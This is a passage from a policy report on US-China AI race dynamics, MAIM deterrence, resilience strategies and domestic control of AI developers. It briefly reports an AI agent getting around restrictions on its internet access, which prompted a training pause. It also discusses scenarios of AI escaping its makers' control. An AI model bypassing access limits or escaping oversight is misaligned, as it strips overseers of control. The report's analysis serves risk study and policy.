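In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root models the United States and China in a series of games, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both choose sabotage. The competition worsens each time Root adds a feature to the model, whether "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI, repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes accumulating shared dangers, such as misuse, AI that pursues the wrong goals, or the spread of the technology. On this account, openness about a country's progress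 would do little by itself to end the sabotage, but openness about shared dangers might.

### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

Kreps and many others assume that uncertainty drives the race, so that more information should calm it. The first well-known model of an AI race gave a different answer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set it up as follows:

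1. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, builds the AI.
4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
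5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner. To the losers it is worth 1 minus their enmity, so with enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with a maximum capability of 1.5.

| What teams know about capability | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
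| Their own and the rival's | 52% | 30% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability cannot tell whether taking a risk would win it the race, so it takes fewer risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. With enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 sets its safety at 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 can be completely safe.

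No government knows as little as the teams in the first row, so the practical comparison is between the other two rows. Publishing capabilities makes the race slightly more dangerous between bitter enemies and slightly safer between milder rivals. Halving the enmity reduces the danger far more than changing what teams know increases it. The chance of disaster also rises with the number of competitors, from 25 per cent with two teams to 70 per cent with five when the teams have no information and an enmity of 1.

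The danger of openness in the model depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by adding luck. Two states make the same trade-off between safety and speed, but a lead only improves the chance of winning, and how much depends on how decisive the race is. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99 per cent of the time when it is 10.

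When rival states learn about each other's progress, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Openness should therefore help if Mazarr is right that advanced AI will emerge unevenly and in small steps. But if a lead of a few months could decide the race, telling two close rivals how close they are might be the most dangerous option.

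The race for the atomic bomb shows both the appeal of this theory and a weakness in it. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up nuclear research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But the American project continued even after Allied investigators had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. By then the project had other purposes, including the war with Japan, and AI has far more uses than a bomb.

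A wider gap in a race between rivals raises the risk if they are bitter enemies, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In the paper's model, the state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or that state is not very capable.

A state may also want to know whether its rival has stopped, which is different from knowing how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model this for two companies and note that the model may also apply to countries. Each company earns more as its technology improves, but advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both companies' earnings. A company wants to continue as long as the proportional gain in profit exceeds the added risk. If another month of development would raise all future profits by 3 per cent and add a 1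 per cent risk of disaster, it keeps going. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would rather stop, provided the other company stops too.

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by that point, because each knows its rival will follow. If there is a delay, each would rather stop second, and the race goes too far. If the delay is very long, they may never stop, which makes disaster certain. Distrust can have the same result, even between rational companies. If each thinks the other is too likely to be reckless and never stop, both race until disaster strikes.

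When trust is moderate, faster detection can make companies less willing to stop. Each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so two companies that would both have stopped immediately may no longer do so. If detection becomes faster still, both stop immediately again. The model treats stopping as permanent, which suits a treaty better than a pause of a few weeks. But it still gives a reason to share news about pauses quickly, even where governments have good reason to keep their capabilities secret.

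### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps wants both speed and openness. She thinks it would be enough for governments to see test results, the scale of training and the computing power in use, without developers publishing their designs. She also expects AGI to help prevent crises, since leaders could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions might backfire. Rival governments could build their own forecasting systems and agree on common methods for testing them.

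Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. The example counts against her proposal as much as for it, because both countries had tested atomic bombs by 1949 and the crises continued for another thirteen years. It was still unclear what either side would do with the weapon once both had it, and the same might be true of AGI.

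Brundage relies on the behavior of AI companies up to 2025 as evidence. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the company might relax its safeguards if competitors did. A few years earlier, developers had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users and then had to withdraw it. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of the shorter schedules, but argues they cannot explain all of them, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

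This is good evidence that commercial rivalry weakens safety, but it is less direct about governments, which do not need to launch a product before a competitor does. Brundage answers that militaries will adopt AI from these same companies and that caution will put them at just as much of a disadvantage. He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs did in the American stock market crash of May 2010.

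The two also expect very different timetables. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Speeding up could remove a decade of ambiguity on Kreps's timetable, but on Brundage's it would save a few months at most, just when developers most need time for testing. The rapid progress since then makes the benefit of going faster look small. Governments could also provide the openness Kreps wants without speeding up, by publishing test results and the scale of training.

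### The case for winning first

Many Americans wanted to develop AI faster in order to beat China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owners complete military dominance, and wanted the United States and its allies to have it first. Later that year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters of racing also argued that a comfortable lead would give the winner time to make its system safe.

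Katzke and Futerman reply that a state cannot count on keeping such a lead. China will easily keep pace if its spies can steal American research, and it has more reason to attack if they can't. China might also hold back because it thinks it can still win, but then the race is close and the United States loses the time it had reserved for safety.

They make a similar argument about losing control of the technology. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. It could gain such a large advantage only by improving very quickly, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and a race would leave even less. Even a system that obeyed its makers would give a company or a few officials overwhelming power at home, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

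This argument is strong against people who expect superintelligence to bring total military dominance, but Katzke and Futerman do not try to show that it would. A reader who expects slower and more widely shared gains can reject the premise of the dispute. Their conclusion that the race is a stag hunt also depends on the assumption that states care above all about survival. Mutual restraint is then better than winning, because winning carries a risk of losing control of the superintelligence. A government that also wanted to dominate its rivals might accept that risk, in which case it would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

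Their example shows how easily fear can lead even a cautious state to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. They would hold back if they thought the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent.

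### Who slowed down in 2026

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if it were sure its rivals would pause, so these answers describe a stag hunt, though they did not commit either man to pausing.

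A month later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A player in a stag hunt who doubts the other hunters would do the same, but so would a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

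In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that step, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators make a company easier to observe but do not slow it down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they would be most useful if they could quickly confirm to competitors that a company had stopped.

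OpenAI did slow down without waiting for other developers. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes pausing part of its training for two weeks in August and delaying its largest planned training run until the end of that month. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI was responding to failures in its own systems and intended to resume once it had better safeguards. These pauses show that a leading developer will accept some delay when the danger is immediate and its own responsibility. They are weaker evidence that a developer would stop over a more distant risk that everyone shares.

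President Trump offered no such pause on behalf of the United States. In late September he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and promised never to stifle AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). An American company that paused could therefore lose ground to competitors at home as well as in China.

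## Deterrence: threatening sabotage or preparing to withstand attack

Governments that refuse to slow down may still try to deter one another, and the two leading proposals differ on whether a state should protect its largest data centres. Under one, the state leaves them open to sabotage so that rivals can stop it from seizing a decisive lead, while under the other it protects them so that rivals would gain little by attacking.

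### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off between the Cold War superpowers.

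Later that year, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja restated the premises in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with superhuman AI scientists could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. No rival would trust its assurances. They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. A recursion might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Developers would also be most likely to lose control of their systems during a recursion, so even allies would have reason to stop it.

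The remaining premises concern feasibility. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres, laboratories and chip supply would take so much time and effort that a developer that tried would fall behind.

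The proposed ladder of sabotage runs from hidden acts to open ones:

1. Spying on the rival's AI projects.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, including deleting code.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

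Several measures are meant to limit how far a dispute escalates. Governments would tell one another which activities would provoke which response. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections and other mutual observation would help an attacker spare data centres that only run consumer services. States would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes, whom warnings about escalation would do little to deter. Most controversially, they would avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

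### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published an early critique. They argued that non-nuclear strikes have limits, that there is no obvious moment to launch one, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. As Mazarr recounts, they feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

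Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, and that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that depend on vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could start with an ambiguous warning and clarify it in regular talks. If talks failed, a minor act of sabotage would show that the rival had crossed a line.

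The comparison with the power grid makes the proposal look stronger than it is. A national blackout would be unmistakable, but the automation of AI research is gradual, and an outsider cannot easily see how much of the work people still do. David Abecassis, another critic, adds that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before a rival could react, though Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If Abecassis is right, a state would have to strike before its rival reached the line, on even weaker evidence.

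They also argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports them, since it finds that the risk of escalation rises both in a race and under a deterrence regime. But adopting the doctrine adds to the danger, because a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a rival at a certain point will look weak if it holds back, even when it does so because its evidence is poor.

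Rehman and his colleagues also questioned whether a credible threat would change the target's behaviour. A state loses its programme whether it abandons it or a rival wrecks it. Suppose the programme is worth 100 and the rival has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. Carrying on is then worth 20 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the state carries on. It would prefer to stop only if a successful attack did more than 25 in damage beyond the loss of the programme.

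Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping development. They want to tie the threat to especially risky methods, so that a rival chooses safer ones. In the same example, suppose that slower development, which the rival would tolerate, is worth 60. The state then prefers the slower route whenever the rival's chance of wrecking the faster one exceeds 40 per cent. This is a much better case for MAIM, but it depends on the state believing both the rival's promise to leave the slower project alone and the ability of the rival's spies to tell the slower project from the faster one.

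*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security at AI projects would also have to be strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, yet weak enough for foreign governments to watch the work and sabotage it. No one has shown that a laboratory can maintain that balance for long, especially as criminals gain better AI tools.

Everyone who matters would also have to know about the threat beforehand. *Against racing to AGI* warns, drawing on nuclear history, that somebody always fails to get the word. President Kennedy said much the same at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. A research director who has never heard of MAIM could cross a red line by approving an ordinary experiment. The same paper expects any such regime to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what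 a state has to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept a time limit, and hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify.

### A threat to strike first, or the ability to survive one

Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM inverts the logic of Cold War deterrence. By the late 1960s neither superpower could gain by firing first, because the other would still have enough weapons to destroy it. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could therefore wait. Under MAIM, states must stay ready to strike first, and a government that waits too long loses its chance to stop its rival. Mazarr concedes that both superpowers sometimes tried to escape their mutual vulnerability and built weapons suited to a first strike, but he thinks their leaders understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

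Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute the difference. They describe MAIM as preemption (in this report's terms, prevention), so they see no need for a surviving force that can retaliate, or even for the victim to know who sabotaged it. They also have a point that a country might lose only a data centre to a false alarm under MAIM, when it could have lost its cities to one in 1962, though that advantage disappears if the fighting spreads.

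In September 2025, MAIM's proponents compared it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. If preemption has to be repeated within a year against a much weaker state, it does not look like a promising basis for stability with China.

Mueller and David Frelinger, a former nuclear analyst, develop the alternative into a strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve little, and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these appear. In the RAND podcast *AGI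 Rideout* (2026), Mueller compares the task to shooting rapids, where the crew cannot control the current and much of the aim is to survive the trip.

The name comes from nuclear strategy. A force that could survive an attack did not have to respond as soon as a warning came in. In the 1950s much of the American deterrent consisted of bombers parked in the open, and a surprise attack might have destroyed many of them on the ground. In 1960 the first American submarine with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol, and missiles in buried silos soon followed. The Soviet Union made its own forces harder to destroy over the same decade. Frelinger says this made errors less dangerous, since leaders no longer faced an all-or-nothing decision and had more time to decide.

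The nuclear history also shows the limits of acting alone. American submarines reassured American leaders, but Soviet leaders still had reasons to fire early until their own forces could survive an attack. Similarly, making American data centres safer would do little to reassure a Chinese government that thought its own were vulnerable. For the strategy to work fully, China would have to become resilient too, and American leaders would have to see that as an advantage.

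Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would gather the best possible intelligence on AI programmes and on accidents or misuse. Each would invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Each would also make its AI industry and wider society resilient, which Mazarr considers the most important part. He expects advanced AI to bring a long series of separate dangers, many of them from terrorists or malfunctioning systems, and threats against a rival's data centres would do nothing about those.

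Both strategies hedge against uncertainty. *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, by another RAND researcher (Chessen 2026), reviews seven archetypal strategies, including deterrence, acceleration and a moratorium, and finds that each depends on assumptions nobody can yet settle. A state that commits too early may therefore lose options it later needs. Spare power supplies and backup copies would be useful in most of these futures, whereas a threat to sabotage a recursion is useful only if a recursion is possible and visible.

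### How each measure changes an attacker's calculation

Suppose that state B is considering sabotage against state A's AI industry. The attack pays if

*p × d × v > c + a × h*

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *d* is the delay it causes in months, *v* is what each month of delay is worth to B, *c* is the cost of mounting the attack, *a* is the chance that A identifies B and responds, and *h* is the harm the response would do.

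To use made-up numbers, suppose an attack has an even chance of causing a six-month delay, and each month of delay is worth 10 to B. B then expects to gain 30. If mounting the attack uses resources worth 5, and B faces an even chance of a response that does it harm worth 30, B expects to lose only 20, so it attacks. Any one of the following changes would stop it.

| Measure | What changes | Expected gain | Expected cost |
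|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 30 | 20 |
| Dispersal | B has to hit more sites, so *c* rises to 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Hardening | *p* falls to 0.3 | 18 | 20 |
| Redundancy and recovery | *d* falls to 3 months | 15 | 20 |
| Attribution | *a* rises to 0.9 | 30 | 32 |
| Secure retaliation | *h* rises to 60 | 30 | 35 |
| B's own countermeasures to A's weapons | *v* falls to 6 | 18 | 20 |

Finished models are easier to disperse than large training runs, which are the most valuable target. A company can copy a finished model and run it at many sites. Splitting one training run between distant data centres is possible but less efficient, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

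Hardening can be digital, such as better passwords, or physical, such as thick concrete. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, and in 2025 only the United States had a conventional bomb designed to reach it. But centrifuges give off little heat, while a frontier data centre may use as much electricity as a city and must release nearly all of it as heat. Its cooling equipment and power lines will remain exposed even if its owner buries the computers. Digital hardening is more practical, and it also protects the models from theft.

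In June 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the global network of the shipping company Maersk. Staff rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, but only because one copy of a vital directory had survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the attack. An AI developer could avoid depending on such luck by keeping offline copies of its models and code, stocking spare electrical transformers and rehearsing repairs. Each of these measures would shorten the delay an attacker could cause.

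Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. The American and British governments took almost eight months to publicly blame the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack. An attacker who expects that much delay may also expect the victim's anger to fade. Sabotage of AI could be even harder to trace, because training runs often fail for reasons other than sabotage. Being able to rule out sabotage could therefore keep a government from retaliating for an accident.

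*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on crisis exercises in which participants had to respond to an AI emergency of uncertain origin. Participants found attribution a pressing need. Before a crisis began, they wanted to have a way to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. The exercises show what officials would first find lacking in a crisis, but they cannot prove that these preparations would work.

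The ability to retaliate raises the expected harm to an attacker, provided that the attack does not destroy that ability. Mazarr wants to preserve a wide range of tools for retaliation, so that no state could imagine getting away with an attack that relied on superintelligence. Nuclear submarines already provide much of this deterrence against attacks that threaten national survival. To deter smaller attacks, such as corrupting a training run, a state needs smaller responses, such as sanctions or cyber operations, and its ability to carry them out must also survive the attack.

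Countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons make attacks with those weapons less likely to succeed. They also make it less frightening to be behind in AI, which weakens a trailing state's motive for a preventive attack. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) recommends that American forces use AI in ways that exploit large numbers, deception, resilient networks and mission command, the practice of letting junior commanders decide how to carry out an order. For instance, an enemy's AI may find targets quickly, but the enemy wastes missiles if many of those targets are decoys.

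An anonymous critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), argues that the plan to develop countermeasures in time is contradictory, because spies who cannot tell when a rival is close to AGI may also fail to spot dangerous new uses of AI early enough. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an army usually has to build, test and practise with a new weapon, which leaves more traces than training a model does. The objection is stronger for new cyberweapons, which may leave almost no traces.

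An attacker would gain less from targeting the population instead of the AI industry if society were more resilient. Mazarr's list includes much better cybersecurity, public training, disaster recovery and plans for running essential services at reduced capacity. In a July 2026 RAND paper, Jackson argues that a country able to manage frequent AI incidents may gain a strategic advantage over one that cannot, and draws comparisons with civil defence and the measures that followed the September 2001 attacks. These preparations would also help against a terrorist or a malfunctioning AI system, neither of which makes the kind of calculation that deterrence is meant to change.

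### Where preparedness is weak

The owner of a data centre pays now for protection against an attack that may never come. *Analytical Evaluation Report* disputes the claim that Rideout would be cheap and calls the burden an "innovation tax", because chips held in reserve and engineers working on security are not improving models. Hendrycks and Khoja count the same expense in favour of MAIM, since a rival that has to protect itself has less to spend on pursuing dominance. The cost depends heavily on the measure. An offline copy of a model costs little, and a company can use spare computers for other work until it needs them, but a buried data centre would be very expensive.

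Private companies own most of the American targets, and they do not bear the full cost of losing them. Suppose protection costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a devastating attack by one percentage point. If the attack would cost the owner $10 billion, protection is worth only $100 million to the owner, who will refuse to pay for it. If the attack would cost the whole country $50 billion, protection is worth $500 million to the public. The government then has to pay for it, require it, or accept the risk. In 2021 criminals got into the network of the Colonial Pipeline's operator through an old account that needed only a password, a weakness that would have been cheap to fix. The operator shut the pipeline down for several days, and drivers across the south-eastern United States ran short of petrol.

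Attackers will also look for whatever the defender has overlooked. In April 2013 gunmen fired rifles from outside the fence of the Metcalf electricity substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. The utility had enough redundancy to keep the lights on by rerouting power, but repairs took almost a month. A developer with armed guards and thick walls may still depend on an unguarded substation nearby, whose large transformers could take years to replace. Frelinger and Mueller are therefore right to speak of the resilience of a whole AI ecosystem.

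Covert attacks that take few resources are the hardest to deter. Suppose that state B, from the earlier example, can use 1 unit of resources on a small act of sabotage that has a 30 per cent chance of delaying A by a month. A month's delay is worth 10 units to B. A has a 10 per cent chance of identifying B, and would then do 10 units of harm in return. B expects to gain 3 units and lose 2, so it attacks even though A is well protected. Twelve such attacks in a year would delay A by 3.6 months on average.

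However, if A's chances of catching each attack are independent, it has a 72 per cent chance of catching at least one of the twelve. B can carry out one successful, deniable attack fairly safely, but a year-long campaign would probably be discovered. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the viability of repeated sabotage among its open questions. MAIM cannot be sustained by sabotage that works only once, and much of Rideout would fail if B could repeat its sabotage undetected. Defenders would do well to spend more on detection than the size of any one attack seems to justify.

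### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

A rival may also see defences as cover for aggression. At a summit in June 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, took opposing but logical positions on defences against nuclear missiles. McNamara told Kosygin that they would speed up the arms race, while Kosygin could not see how anyone could object to a weapon that protected people.

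Missile defences can help a country that strikes first far more than one that is struck first. Suppose that a country has 2,000 nuclear warheads and its rival has 500 interceptors that never miss. If the country attacks with all its warheads, 1,500 get through, so the interceptors do not save the rival. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 1,500 warheads on the ground, its interceptors can stop the remaining 500.

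The Soviet leaders had accepted limits on missile defences by May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It restricted each country to two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The two countries reduced this to one site each in 1974. The United States completed a site in North Dakota the following year and closed it within months, while the Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow.

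The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not end the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile, a technology the United States had developed partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. But each could be confident that its missiles would get through if it had to retaliate. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Those defences could not have stopped a full Russian attack, but a government that fears for its deterrent will plan for how a rival's defences might improve, and Russia began work on weapons to get around them.

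The ABM Treaty is a poor precedent for keeping AI projects vulnerable on purpose, though *Superintelligence Strategy* treats it as one. The treaty left cities open to retaliation, but it allowed both sides to bury their missiles and hide them at sea so that no first strike could succeed. MAIM would leave AI projects open to a first strike.

But data centres differ from both cities and missiles, and the right comparison depends on what AI can do. If advanced AI could produce a shield against nuclear weapons, a rival would see a heavily protected data centre as something like a factory for missile defences, and the history of the treaty would support MAIM. If Fearon is right that no such shield is possible, protecting a data centre is more like protecting a power station. A foreign government cannot tell which is the case from the data centre's defences, and it may well assume the worst.

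The danger is greater if the two sides adopt different doctrines. *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Chinese leaders could see American hardening as preparation for a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend much the same inference, arguing that a state that hardens its projects while refusing inspections and talks has confirmed its hostile intentions. If Beijing followed MAIM while Washington followed Rideout, Beijing could treat each American precaution as a reason to attack. Washington would do better to begin with backups, repairs to the power grid and ways of tracing attacks. These measures do not hide a project and are hard to mistake for a bid for dominance.

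### The fear that protection leaves in place

Preparedness makes an attack less useful to a trailing state, but it does not make that state's future any safer. In the calculation above, A's dispersal, hardening, redundancy, attribution and retaliation do not change *v*, the value B puts on each month of delay. If B is afraid enough, *v* may rise until even a poor chance of success seems worth taking. B could also respond without attacking A's AI industry, by racing harder, stealing more, or starting a fight over something else while it still has the stronger army.

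The most dangerous period may be while a state is building its defences, because its rival can see its chance of a successful attack slipping away. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, argued for acting soon, warning that Iran was moving its nuclear work into a "zone of immunity", meaning places such as Fordow that Israeli bombs could not reach. His argument had serious supporters in the government, but Israel did not attack Iran's main nuclear sites until 2025, so a state that sees its chance shrinking does not always go to war. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think Russia might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' AI projects or stealing their models.

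A state that plans to harden its data centres could reduce this danger by working gradually across many sites and keeping its rival informed. It could also start early, while the stakes are still modest and a rival has less to fear from waiting. None of these steps would address the rival's main worry, which is what the leader will do with its advantage.

B can lower *v* by securing its own nuclear forces and preparing for A's new weapons. A can lower it only by giving B reason to expect a tolerable future. To do this, Mazarr relies on formal commitments and visible restraint in using new capabilities. Any such promise from Washington would also depend on its control over the private companies that build American AI.

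## Domestic competence: governing one's own AI developers

Domestic competence is a state's ability to control its AI developers and use AI well. Writers on AI and war seldom treat it as one subject. Different people have argued separately that preventing accidents and theft gives rivals less to fear, that a government able to bind its companies can make credible promises, and that a country that uses AI well has less need to be first.

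### Accidents, theft and nuclear locks

A badly run AI laboratory can unintentionally harm people in other countries. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control might shut down a hospital abroad, or a terrorist might steal a model that helps to make a pathogen. A rival state that fears such events has a reason to sabotage the laboratory even if it trusts the host government. James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, expects AGI to cause more trouble by spreading weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups than by enabling conquest. He thinks the United States and China could share an interest in preventing this, much as the superpowers came to do with the spread of nuclear weapons. He also thinks this spread will be harder to prevent than that of nuclear weapons, because the same biological research brings enormous benefits and outsiders can hardly tell which work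 is dangerous.

The superpowers faced a version of this problem around 1960. The United States had placed nuclear weapons across Western Europe, some of them on allied aircraft guarded by only a few American soldiers. Soviet leaders especially feared that West Germany would gain control of such weapons. In June 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy permissive action links for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for American forces, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). These locks prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher authority.

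That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. The United States shared the idea without handing over its designs. The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its own weapons, but it is hard to say how much the American example contributed.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), along with later American decisions about China, Pakistan and Russia. He argues that rivals with a shared interest in safety may still not share the technology, because much depends on how complicated it is. A general description was enough for the first locks, but later ones were built so deeply into the weapon that explaining them could reveal how the weapon worked. Scientists could pass on that kind of knowledge only after years of contact had taught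 them to trust one another and to recognise which subjects to avoid.

American and Russian laboratories developed such relationships in the 1990s, but American and Chinese laboratories had less time. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American allegations of Chinese espionage. Cooperation on protecting nuclear materials later resumed, and in 2016 the two governments opened a joint centre for it outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that now helps keep experts from both countries talking.

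Some AI safety practices, like the first nuclear locks, can be shared without giving away anything valuable. For example, one laboratory can tell another to test its agents on computers that cannot reach the internet. But explaining how to detect deception in a particular model may require revealing details of how the developer trained it. If Ding is right, governments could share the simple practices now, but sharing the more complicated ones would depend on relationships that take years to build and that one spying scandal can end.

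The locks reduced the fear that somebody would use a weapon without permission, but they did not make the superpowers trust each other. The Cuban missile crisis began four months after Kennedy's decision. The locks also made it safer for the United States to spread its weapons more widely in Europe, which did little to reassure Moscow.

Better security against theft can also backfire, since it would shut out the spies who give Beijing hope of keeping pace. Washington could soften the effect by letting Chinese customers use some finished products, but it would have to accept that those customers might learn from the products.

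### Promises that bind companies

Putnam (1988) argues in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that negotiators bargain with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the people at home who have to accept the result. He calls the set of deals that a country's constituents would accept its "win-set". Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. A leader may later break the agreement by choice, or may want to keep it but fail because people at home refuse to carry it out. Putnam calls the second case involuntary defection.

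His article begins with the Bonn summit of 1978, where President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Congress had blocked much of his energy programme, but the law would soon allow him to lift price controls without its approval, and he began to do so the next year. A promise that depended on a new vote in Congress would have been worth much less to the Germans and Japanese, who were making concessions in return.

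Promises about AI depend on companies as well as legislatures. Suppose Washington promises that American developers will be careful, and Beijing thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the promise is sincere. Three companies lead the field, and each has an 80 per cent chance of complying voluntarily. If they decide independently, the chance that all three comply is only 51 per cent, so Beijing should put the chance that the promise holds at 46 per cent. If a well-enforced law raised each company's chance of complying to 98 per cent, the promise would have an 85 per cent chance of holding. That is above the 67 per cent confidence in its rival that a country needed in the stag hunt described earlier before it was worth being careful itself, and the law would achieve this without changing Beijing's opinion of American sincerity.

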